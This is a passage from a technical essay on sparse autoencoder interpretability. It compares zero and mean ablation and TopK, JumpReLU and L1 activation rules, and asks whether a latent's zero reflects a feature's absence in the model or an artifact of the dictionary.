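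| P ablated under the L1 rule | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| P ablated under TopK, error left out | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU and TopK give P its full strength of 3.0, so the subtraction removes all of it. The L1 rule shrinks P to 2.5 and leaves the other 0.5 in the reconstruction error, so adding the error back restores that 0.5.

Re-encoding the edited activation would not reveal this residue. In the example, ablating any active latent under the L1 rule leaves a residue of exactly λ/2, which is also the largest value the rule maps to zero. The SAE would therefore set P to zero even though the activation still extends 0.5 along P's direction. In a trained dictionary, the shortfall varies from token to token, and some residues would be large enough to reactivate the latent.

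TopK outputs zero for R on token A, so ablating R has no effect. The model still receives the full 0.9 along R's direction, because TopK left it in the error. A researcher who ablated each latent in turn might conclude that R plays no part in the model's output on this token, even though the experiment never removed R's component. Similarly, the "S" latent, 6510, was zero on "short", so ablating it there could not have shown whether the model used the first letter.

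An experimenter can also make R active by accident. If they remove P and encode the result again under TopK, R takes P's place among the top k latents. The activation along R's direction is the same before and after, so the model has not strengthened R in response to losing P.

One way to avoid both problems is to subtract the activation vector's whole component along the latent's direction, regardless of the latent's value. In the example, this removes 3.0 for P and 0.9 for R under every rule. Real dictionaries have overlapping directions, though, so this would also remove part of what other latents contribute.

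### Replacing the activation with its mean

Mean-ablation sets the latent to r, its average over some set of inputs, instead of to zero. This adds (r − zⱼ)dⱼ to the activation. The aim is to remove the latent's variation across inputs while keeping its usual level. But on any input where the latent was zero, the edit adds r dⱼ.

Under JumpReLU, R is 0.9 on both tokens, so its mean over the two is also 0.9. Under TopK, it is 0 on A and 0.9 on B, with a mean of 0.45. The table shows the activation's extent along R's direction in each case:

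| Edit to R | JumpReLU, A | JumpReLU, B | TopK, A | TopK, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Set to its mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.45 |

With JumpReLU, mean-ablation does nothing, because R does not vary. With TopK, using it to neutralise R would instead increase the component on token A by half, because the error already contains 0.9 and the edit adds 0.45.

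The choice between zero and the mean is older than SAEs. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues fixed ordinary units of image classifiers at a constant value to see how much a network relied on them. They argue that the value must not depend on the input, but that the choice of constant still matters because a value the unit hardly ever takes would probably do drastic damage. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, they ablated growing numbers of feature maps and found that fixing them at their mean harmed accuracy significantly more than fixing them at zero. They used zero in all their other experiments. One possible reason for the result is that a ReLU unit with many zeros and a few large values is seldom near its mean, but they do not test this, and feature maps in a classifier are much denser than SAE latents.

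The difference between zero-ablating and mean-ablating an SAE latent depends on which inputs go into the mean. Suppose a latent is active on 0.4% of ordinary tokens, with an average strength of 5 when active. Its mean over all tokens is 0.02, so mean-ablation is almost the same as zero-ablation. If the mean is instead taken over prompts for a task where the latent is active half the time, it is 2.5, and mean-ablation substantially shifts the model's activations along the latent's direction on every prompt where the latent was zero.

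### Comparing the two baselines on four models

Guo and colleagues worked with task means of this second kind. They studied GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They tracked the log-probability of the correct answer. They estimated an ablation's effect by multiplying the edit by the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in the activation.

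Write z for the latent's activation at a position and g for the gradient along its direction. The estimated average effects are then, summed over positions,

zero-ablation: −mean(z) mean(g) − cov(z, g)

mean-ablation: (r − mean(z)) mean(g) − cov(z, g).

The covariance term is the same in both formulas, and it is large when the model is more sensitive to the latent's direction on the prompts where the latent is active. The results for the two baselines differ by r × mean(g), the estimated effect of adding the constant amount r on every prompt. If r equals the latent's average at that position on the tested prompts, the first term of the mean-ablation formula is zero, leaving only the covariance.

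A small case from the paper makes this concrete. A latent is 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, and the output is its square divided by 4:

| Latent's original value | Change when set to 0 | Change when set to its mean, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Zero-ablation affects only the inputs on which the latent was active. Mean-ablation also affects the inputs on which it was inactive, and its effects on the two groups partly cancel in the average. The gradient estimates would be −1 for zero-ablation and −0.5 for mean-ablation, twice the true values, because the output curves and the gradient gives only its slope at the starting point.

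In the real models, the covariance term was larger than the other term for 17% to 52% of latent-task pairs under zero-ablation and 22% to 52% under mean-ablation. The other term did not vanish under mean-ablation because Guo and colleagues took r from a separate set of prompts for the whole task, but computed the effects within groups of prompts that shared an answer and a length. Explaining ablation only by a latent's average activation would therefore often miss more than half of the estimated effect.

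### Latents that are zero at the last token

Much of the study concerns a common shortcut for predicting an ablation's effect without intervening. A researcher can fit a linear probe that relates the answer's log-probability to the activation's component along a latent's direction at the final position, where the model produces the answer. The predicted effect is the probe's slope times the change the ablation would make at that position.

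A latent that is zero at the final position on every prompt can still affect the answer, because it may be active on earlier tokens and the model's attention layers can carry its contribution forward. Zero-ablating it at the final position changes nothing, and the probe predicts no effect. A statistical method picked 756 combinations of latent and task as related, using activations averaged over the prompt. For 548 of these, zero-ablation had a non-negligible estimated effect, and in 213 of the 548 the latent was zero at the final position on every prompt.

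Under mean-ablation, this group disappears, because setting the latent to its mean activates it at the final position too. The probe then gives a prediction, but often one with the wrong sign:

| Model | Zero at the final position but with an estimated effect | Wrong sign under zero-ablation | Wrong sign under mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 of 46 | 24% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 of 230 | 11% | 29% |
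| Gemma 2 9B | 130 of 457 | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 23 | 13% | 35% |

Over all four models, the share of wrong signs rises from 15% to 31%. With the same language model, SAE and prompts, the choice of baseline changes which latents look irrelevant from the final position. Guo and colleagues designed this breakdown after seeing their main results. "Effect" here means the gradient estimate. They measured the actual effects of ablating single latents only with the zero baseline, so these experiments do not establish which baseline is more informative.

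For zero-ablation, the gradient estimates had the same sign as the measured effect in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was any effect. The probe's predictions matched in 17% to 35% of them, counting predictions of no change as failures. The measured effects also show that a large subtraction can have little effect on the output. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one latent, an edit of length 97, raised this to 0.353, while removing another, an edit of length 24, raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues selected this example to illustrate the contrast, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

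### The same ablation in another dictionary

If zero were a neutral baseline and a property of the studied model, ablating the same feature in two dictionaries should have the same effect. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained L1-penalized ReLU dictionaries on the same activations from different random seeds, and paired latents across dictionaries so that their decoder directions agreed as closely as possible. Li then ablated each latent and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's change.

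Only 12% of pairs passed at a middle layer of DINOv2, compared with 41% at a late layer of SigLIP and 70% at a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. Many pairs failed because their directions matched poorly, but a good match did not guarantee a pass. Li also copied the dictionaries, keeping every decoder direction but shuffling the encoder rows and biases among the latents. The partners then had identical directions but were active on different tokens, and none of the 640 pairs passed. The contribution that an ablation removes depends as much on where and how strongly the latent was active as on its direction.

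Li found that comparing the subtracted vectors at the edited layer, with the same limit of 0.25, predicted the result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. (The two can come apart. For one pair, the error was 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, and this persisted on new images.) The same measure can compare activation rules in the six-latent example, where the directions and scores are identical by construction. The table takes JumpReLU as the first dictionary and sums over tokens A and B:

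| Ablated latent | JumpReLU against L1 | JumpReLU against TopK |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.03 | 0 |
| Q | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| R | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Ablating P or Q is the same intervention under all three rules, but ablating R is not. Under the L1 rule, ablating R removes less than half of it on each token, while under TopK it removes all of R on B and none on A. Li compared only dictionaries with the same rule, so there are no measurements of how often ablations differ between rules in practice.

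### Is zero a latent's default value?

Any ablation compares what happened with an alternative that someone has to choose. Philosophers of causation have a related problem. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. A rule of the same form applies to a forest that burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist lights it. When both happen, most people call each a cause of the fire, but few would say that the antidote caused the man to survive.

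Christopher Hitchcock, in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007), divides the values of a variable into default and deviant. The default is roughly the value to expect if nothing intervenes. For example, coffee is free of poison by default. Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015), add this idea to formal causal models by ranking possible situations from more to less normal. To show that something was a cause, one has to point to an alternative situation that has a different outcome and is at least as normal as what actually happened. Normal can mean statistically frequent, in line with a social norm, or in line with how a thing is supposed to function. The model's equations do not determine the ranking, so whoever builds the model has to supply it.

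Under the theory, changing a deviant value to the default is an accepted comparison, while the reverse carries little weight. If a latent's default is zero, ablating an active latent is therefore accepted, but asking what would have happened if a zero latent had been active is the reverse comparison. A latent's being zero would then rarely count as a cause.

There is a reasonable case for setting a latent to zero, since zero is by far the most frequent value of most latents. In Li's dictionaries, between 76 of 3,072 and 552 of 6,144 latents were active on an average token, so 91% to 98% were zero. A latent at zero also adds nothing to the reconstruction. Finally, zero is a value the latent takes on real inputs, which is often not true of its mean. Under JumpReLU, the mean of a rare latent usually lies between zero and the threshold, and no input can produce a value in that gap.

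The dictionary's design largely determines how often latents are zero, which weakens the argument from frequency. Under TopK, the researcher sets the minimum share of zeros by choosing k. Li's control dictionaries had random, fixed decoder directions but used the same penalty, width and activations as the ordinary dictionaries. At the middle layer of DINOv2, the controls had 1,177 active latents per token, compared with 552 in the ordinary dictionaries. DINOv2 was the same in both cases, so it alone cannot explain the 625 extra zeros per token in the ordinary dictionaries. Frequency also depends on the inputs. An Arabic latent is usually zero on web text but usually active on Arabic text, and some latents are active on most tokens of any kind.

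A feature can contribute to the activation even when its latent is zero and adds nothing to the reconstruction. R on token A is one example, and the decoder's constant offset b can produce others. The offset doesn't count against sparsity, so training tends to store in it whatever all tokens have in common. Suppose a feature is present on every token with a strength between 2 and 3. The SAE can put 2 into the offset and use a latent for the remainder, which is between 0 and 1. A zero on the latent then stands for a strength of 2, so ablating the latent only reduces the feature to 2. Li's dictionaries also subtract the average token before encoding, so a code with no active latents stands for the average token plus a learned offset. In such a dictionary, setting a latent to zero can return a feature to its usual level, which is what mean-ablation is supposed to do.

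## Whether absence belongs to the model or to the dictionary

An SAE's design helps determine both which latents are zero and what a zero stands for. It doesn't follow that absence itself depends on the design, because an unreliable instrument can still measure something real. One could take any of three views:

- On the model view, an activation contains some features and lacks others, and each activation rule estimates which, well or badly.
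- On the design view, "absent" only has a meaning relative to a particular dictionary and rule.
- On the survival view, a report of absence starts out relative to a dictionary, but becomes evidence about the model if it holds up when researchers change the dictionary.

### When an activation has only one list of features

The model view requires an activation to determine its own list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out when it does. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions with non-negative strengths, x = Az, and that

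‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some positive γ and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. If two different lists gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and A would map it to zero, which the condition forbids. Given the right directions, every zero in the list therefore follows from the activation.

The main theorem restricts when a different set of directions can describe the activations equally well. Suppose every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Then no other equally well-behaved dictionary of the same size can reproduce all activations exactly with K features per input. No dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than K, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K on some inputs. Peng and colleagues call the features of this unique dictionary atomic.

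The free variation of strengths turns out to be crucial for absence. Suppose that "dog" and "poodle" always have strength 1 in texts about poodles. The activation is then

1 × dog + 1 × poodle = 0 × dog + 1 × (dog + poodle).

Both sides describe the same vector, but "dog" is present on the left and absent on the right. This is another case of absorption, and the activation alone doesn't determine which description is correct. Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the more specific feature can be stronger than the general one. If "dog" is at 0.5 and "poodle" is at 1, using the combined direction at 1 would require "dog" to be at −0.5, which a non-negative code doesn't allow. Whether "dog" is absent from one activation therefore depends on how the feature strengths vary across all the other activations.

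The view that absence belongs to the model would have more direct support if scores with and without a feature were clearly separated. In the toy feature from the gated SAE paper, the scores overlap, so moving the boundary changes how many occurrences the latent misses. If the average score with the feature present were 8 instead of 2, any boundary between 4 and 6 would misclassify fewer than one in 10,000 tokens of either kind, so all reasonable rules would classify almost every token the same way. Real latents seem less cleanly separated, judging by the borderline scores in the sign-aware dictionaries of Wieciech and colleagues.

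The atomic theory does not imply a gap either. Its results on trained dictionaries assume that strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, so any positive threshold misses some weak occurrences. It also counts a feature as recovered if some threshold on a latent's activation reproduces the feature's occurrences well. Even if the theory is right, a zero in a dictionary's output need not mean that the feature is absent.

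### Evidence for atomic features

A model probably has more features than a real dictionary has directions. Peng and colleagues prove that a good dictionary with m directions still recovers any feature that is at least C times as frequent as all features ranked below the m-th combined, where C is a constant. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer features.

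The test used TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, which a standard method finds without requiring sparsity, the figure was at most 15%.

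This is good evidence that training finds something stable, but the result goes well beyond what the theorem guarantees. If feature frequencies fell with the square of their rank and C were 1, the guarantee would cover only the 64 most common features in a dictionary of 4,096, whereas about 2,900 persisted. The researchers' simulations also recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the bound may be loose. But persistence could also come from a bias that all TopK dictionaries share, whether or not the model is built from atomic features.

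### Activation rules as projections

The design view starts from the fact that each rule builds in an assumption about how features are laid out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, bring these assumptions out by writing the rules as projections. A projection replaces the scores s with the nearest point in an allowed set C:

z = the point p in C that minimizes ‖p − s‖².

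For ReLU, C contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors in C must also have at most k non-zero entries. The scores on token A are (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5), so the nearest point in ReLU's C changes only U's score, from −0.5 to 0. For TopK with k = 2, the nearest point is (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0, 0). R becomes zero because TopK's C contains no vector with three positive entries. For the same reason, no activation could make P, Q and R active together.

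JumpReLU subtracts a threshold from each score and then combines two projections. One replaces negative values with zero, and the other determines which latents get the threshold added back. With a threshold of 0.5, R's score of 0.9 becomes 0.4 and then 0.9 again, while S's score of 0.4 becomes −0.1 and then zero.

The allowed set also shapes the region of activations on which a latent is active. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, this region has a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Under TopK, the region consists of pyramid-like pieces that widen away from the origin. Without biases, multiplying an activation by a positive number leaves the ranking of scores unchanged, so the same latents stay active and TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by length. TopK also builds in the assumption that every concept needs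 the same number of latents.

### Concepts that each rule misses

Hindupur and colleagues built datasets that violate these assumptions. In one, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane. A flat boundary could isolate the clusters far from the origin but not the nearer ones. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one, because a latent that covered a near cluster also had to be active on others. For example, a latent active on three equally large clusters would have a precision of one third and a recall of 1 for each, which gives an F1 score of 0.5. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both near and far clusters.

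A second data set had five clusters in 128 dimensions. The points varied along 6 dimensions in the simplest cluster and 126 in the most complex. TopK brought a cluster's reconstruction error below 20% of its variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. With k = 8, it could do this for the simplest cluster, but it left most of the variation in the more complex ones without an active latent. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all of them.

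The same problems appeared in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to reconstruct it well, while ReLU and JumpReLU detected each part of speech best at a different sparsity level. Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which compares the activation's distances to learned points instead of computing weighted sums. Its best latents had perfect F1 scores on the clusters in the plane and on the parts of speech.

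These experiments are strong evidence that the design determines which occurrences a latent misses, but they do not show that absence itself is relative to the design. The experimenters knew which cluster each point came from and graded every dictionary against those labels, as a proponent of the model view would. Their concepts were also mutually exclusive, whereas the features in a language model's activation are supposed to add together. Proponents of the design view can reasonably reply that nobody has such labels for a language model, and that a low reconstruction error does not show whether a rule's assumptions hold.

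### Priors behind the zeros

One can also state the assumptions as probabilities. Since minimizing an SAE's loss amounts to finding the most probable code, each rule implies a prior, meaning how probable each code was before anyone saw the activation. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive these priors:

| Rule | Prior on the number of active latents | Prior on strengths |
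|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | None | Large strengths are exponentially less likely |
| TopK | Exactly k, with every set of k equally likely | All strengths up to a maximum are equally likely |
| BatchTopK | Varies between tokens, with an average of k | As for TopK |
| JumpReLU | Varies, with no fixed average | As for TopK |

Unlike TopK's prior, BatchTopK's would allow R to be active alongside P and Q at k = 2, as long as other tokens use fewer latents. JumpReLU's prior doesn't limit the number of active latents, but each additional one makes the code less likely by the same factor.

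The L1 prior is a continuous distribution, so it gives no probability to a strength of exactly zero. Taken literally, it implies that every feature is present on every token, usually very weakly. The most probable code can still contain zeros, because a prior that favors small values can pull the best estimate to zero. An L1 zero therefore cannot mean "this feature is probably absent", even if the prior is correct.

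Under all four priors, a text's tokens are independent and the expected sparsity is the same at each position. Lubana and colleagues found that language models violate these assumptions. They estimated that the number of dimensions along which activations vary, a rough measure of how many concepts the activations contain, rises steadily through the text. If more features are present at later positions, a fixed k should produce more wrong zeros there.

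They also prove that too small a budget makes latents switch on and off between similar activations. If the activations near some point vary in more than k dimensions, no fixed set of k latents can reconstruct them all accurately, so a dictionary with low error must use different latents for activations that are arbitrarily close together. Some latents then become zero even though the model's state has hardly changed.

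Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first predicts as much of an activation as possible from earlier tokens and then finds a sparse code for what is left. A zero in that code can mean that the feature was predictable from context. For example, a word in the middle of an Arabic text could get a zero for "Arabic" because the whole text is Arabic.

But matching the prior to the data does not guarantee better features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes synthetic data in which each of 3,200 features was present with the same probability. The number present varied around an average of 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK's prior on the number of active latents fits better than TopK's. Yet TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and BatchTopK only 3. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, still far more than BatchTopK,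 JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries. The researchers suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries change existing features as well as adding new ones. If dictionaries found the model's true features, larger ones should only add new ones. The experiments used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Latents without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others overlapped with several of the smaller dictionary's latents, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined features.

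Training for sparsity encourages such combinations. A small dictionary might have three latents for colors and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one, in which case no latent stands for "blue" alone. The researchers found similar combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke down a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. On a text about Einstein, a separate "scientist" latent could be zero because the "Einstein" latent already contributes that direction.

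Peng and colleagues reply that such losses are temporary. They looked at the latent that best detected words starting with "a" in two dictionaries of different sizes, both with k = 32, and recorded how often it was active on words with different second letters:

| Words starting with | Recall with 512 latents | Recall with 2,048 latents |
|---|---|---|
| ah | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ab | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| ap | 0.88 | 0.34 |
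| as | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The larger dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its general "a" latent was usually zero on those words. The embedding model was the same, so these zeros came from the dictionary. In still larger dictionaries, which also had higher values of k, detection of "a" improved again. When the researchers raised k in the smaller dictionaries to 128, the value used in the largest, the dip in detection disappeared. In this case the view that absence belongs to the model looks right, because the zeros were errors that a better choice of k corrected.

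However, a larger dictionary may not separate every combined latent. If "blue" and "square" always had equal strengths, nine combined latents would reproduce every blue, red or green shape exactly, with fewer active latents. But a single combined direction cannot match both strengths if they vary independently. The dispute between the two papers therefore depends partly on how independently features vary inside real models, which the persistence of directions does not show.

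### Dictionaries from different seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size differ when only the random starting weights change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations but should not count as a complete list of the features the model uses.

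Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, changing only the seed, and calculated how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%. Reappearance also depended on the activation rule:

| Rule | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
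|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Removing a set of stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This supports the view that absence belongs to the model, since the latents that differ between dictionaries mostly have little effect on its predictions. But someone interested in a rare feature may need one of those latents.

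Different latents can also describe the same part of the activation. Suppose one dictionary covers a plane with four latents pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another has the same four rotated by 45°. An activation of length 1 at 0° needs one latent in the first dictionary and two in the second, each at 0.71. At 45°, the numbers are reversed. The dictionaries share no latents, but both show whether the activation has a component in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of different runs lay in much the same subspaces. When they put 20 features in one plane in synthetic data, latents for those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A claim that the activation has nothing in a whole subspace may therefore be reproducible even when claims about individual latents are not.

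If a latent with a random encoder row can earn a convincing label, the label is weak evidence that the latent's zeros track anything in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary trained dictionaries with versions in which the researchers fixed either the encoder rows or the decoder directions at random values, or kept the decoder directions close to random ones. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries, and 0.73 on causal edits, compared with 0.72. The loosest baseline was only partly random, since training could still change up to 36% of a direction's squared length.

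Reproducibility is harder to get by accident than a high interpretability score. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the scores could still be high, but few latents were stable across seeds.

### Testing whether an absence survives

The survival view makes use of this by asking which zeros remain when the dictionary changes. Each check addresses a different explanation for a zero:

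| What the researcher changes or tests | Explanation that survival makes unlikely | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, with the same directions | One rule's boundary or ranking | Wrong directions |
| The sparsity setting | Too few places or too high a penalty | All the settings were too sparse |
| The seed | An accident of the starting weights | A mistake that training favors every time |
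| The size | Absorption or combination at one size | The feature is too rare for every size tried |
| The feature's effect on the output | The model uses the feature here despite the zero | The feature is present but unused |

R on token A fails the first step because it is zero under TopK with k = 2 but active under the other three settings. In the larger "a" dictionary, most zeros on words starting with "ab" would fail the size check, because the smaller dictionary's latent was active on 96% of those words.

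To compare dictionaries that differ in seed or size, a researcher first has to match their latents. The usual criterion is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. At 0.7, the two directions share only about half of their squared length. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked whether latents matched this way respond to the same tokens. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70m with k = 64 or 128, the median correlation between matched activations was 0.90. For the second-best match it was at most 0.03, so the criterion seems to find the right partner.

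Two latents can be highly correlated and still differ in many of their zeros. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, at strength 10 on half of them and strength 1 on the rest. Its partner is identical except that it is zero on the 50 weaker tokens. Their correlation is 0.995, although the partner misses half of the occurrences. A survival test should therefore compare the zeros directly, preferably on tokens where the feature is weak.

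The sparsity check can fail because the dictionaries stop being comparable. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable across seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256, where most latents had died. Even among those still in use, only about 16% were stable. If a zero disappears at k = 256, the feature may have been present all along, or the latent may no longer detect the same thing.

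In the causal test, the researcher removes the activation's whole component along the feature's direction and checks whether the output changes. Ablating only the latent would have no effect, because it is already zero. The same removal should change the output on texts where the feature is clearly present. If it doesn't, the direction may be wrong. A claim that "S" was absent from "short" would have failed this test, because Chanin and colleagues showed that the model was using the letter. Lim and colleagues caution that matched latents need not play the same causal role, so each dictionary needs its own causal test.

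### Agreement from shared assumptions

Passing several checks is weaker evidence that a feature is absent if all the dictionaries share a mistake. U is zero on token A under all four settings, but all four forbid negative activations. AbsTopK with k = 4, which allows them, gives U an activation of −0.5. The four settings agreed because they shared a restriction, and they all missed a component that was there.

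Rare features can produce the same false agreement. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, all four kinds of dictionary recovered almost exclusively the most common features from synthetic data with unequal feature frequencies. A comparison of those dictionaries would have found no active latent in any of them for most of the rare features, even on inputs that contained those features. The atomic theory also predicts this, because it implies that dictionaries of every practical size begin with the same common features.

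Dictionaries trained from different seeds can likewise agree because they make the same error. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, yet L1 dictionaries did poorly on *SynthSAEBench* and in the sensitivity tests, so their boundaries and directions may be consistently wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues also gave every run the same data in the same order, as did Lim and colleagues, who think this probably made the dictionaries easier to match.

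Defenders of the survival view can answer that a shared assumption can be tested once it is identified. A signed activation rule tests whether negative values matter, a probe trained on labels can find a rare feature that every SAE leaves out, and a causal test does not depend on sparsity. But most of these methods still look for a single direction, so they would not reliably detect a feature that the model represents in another way. Surviving these tests can therefore make an absence much more credible, but it can't prove it.

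### When the feature comes in degrees

The survival test also rests on the assumption that T is either present or absent. T scores 0.1 on token A, so a plain ReLU makes it active while the other three settings make it zero. The activation extends 0.1 along T's direction. There is nothing more to discover about it, so calling T "absent" or "barely present" is a choice of words.

Many concepts vary continuously in this way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents age, temperature and color along smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved activations gradually between typical values, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's word probabilities also changed smoothly, so its behavior had no sharp boundary either.

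When a model represents a concept along a curve, the meaning of a zero depends on how the dictionary divides the concept among latents. If each latent covers one stretch of the curve, a "hot" latent is zero on a text about mild weather because the temperature has a different value there. If a few latents together span the space that contains the curve, a zero is only the value of one coordinate. For example, if the weekdays lie on a circle in a plane, one coordinate is zero at two points on the circle, although a weekday is just as present there as anywhere else.

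Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two solutions. In synthetic data with known curves and surfaces, dictionaries came closest to the second solution at around four active latents, and did worse with fewer or more. The researcher's choice of sparsity can thus change what a zero means for the same concept. Bhalla and colleagues also think some of the variation between seeds arises because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve.

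The model view can accommodate graded features if its defenders give up the word "absent". Token A's activation does extend 0.1 along T's direction, and a researcher can report that amount without drawing a boundary. Defenders of the design view reply that someone still has to supply the direction, and for a curved concept several sets of directions may serve equally well.

On the survival view, a graded feature can count as absent from an input if removing its component changes the output by less than a stated tolerance. Suppose removing one unit along P's direction changes the log-probability of the next word by 0.1, and the effect is proportional to the amount removed. Removing P's 0.2 from token B then changes the log-probability by 0.02, so P is absent at a tolerance of 0.05 and present at a tolerance of 0.01. The model determines the size of the effect, but the researcher chooses the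 tolerance based on what they need to know.
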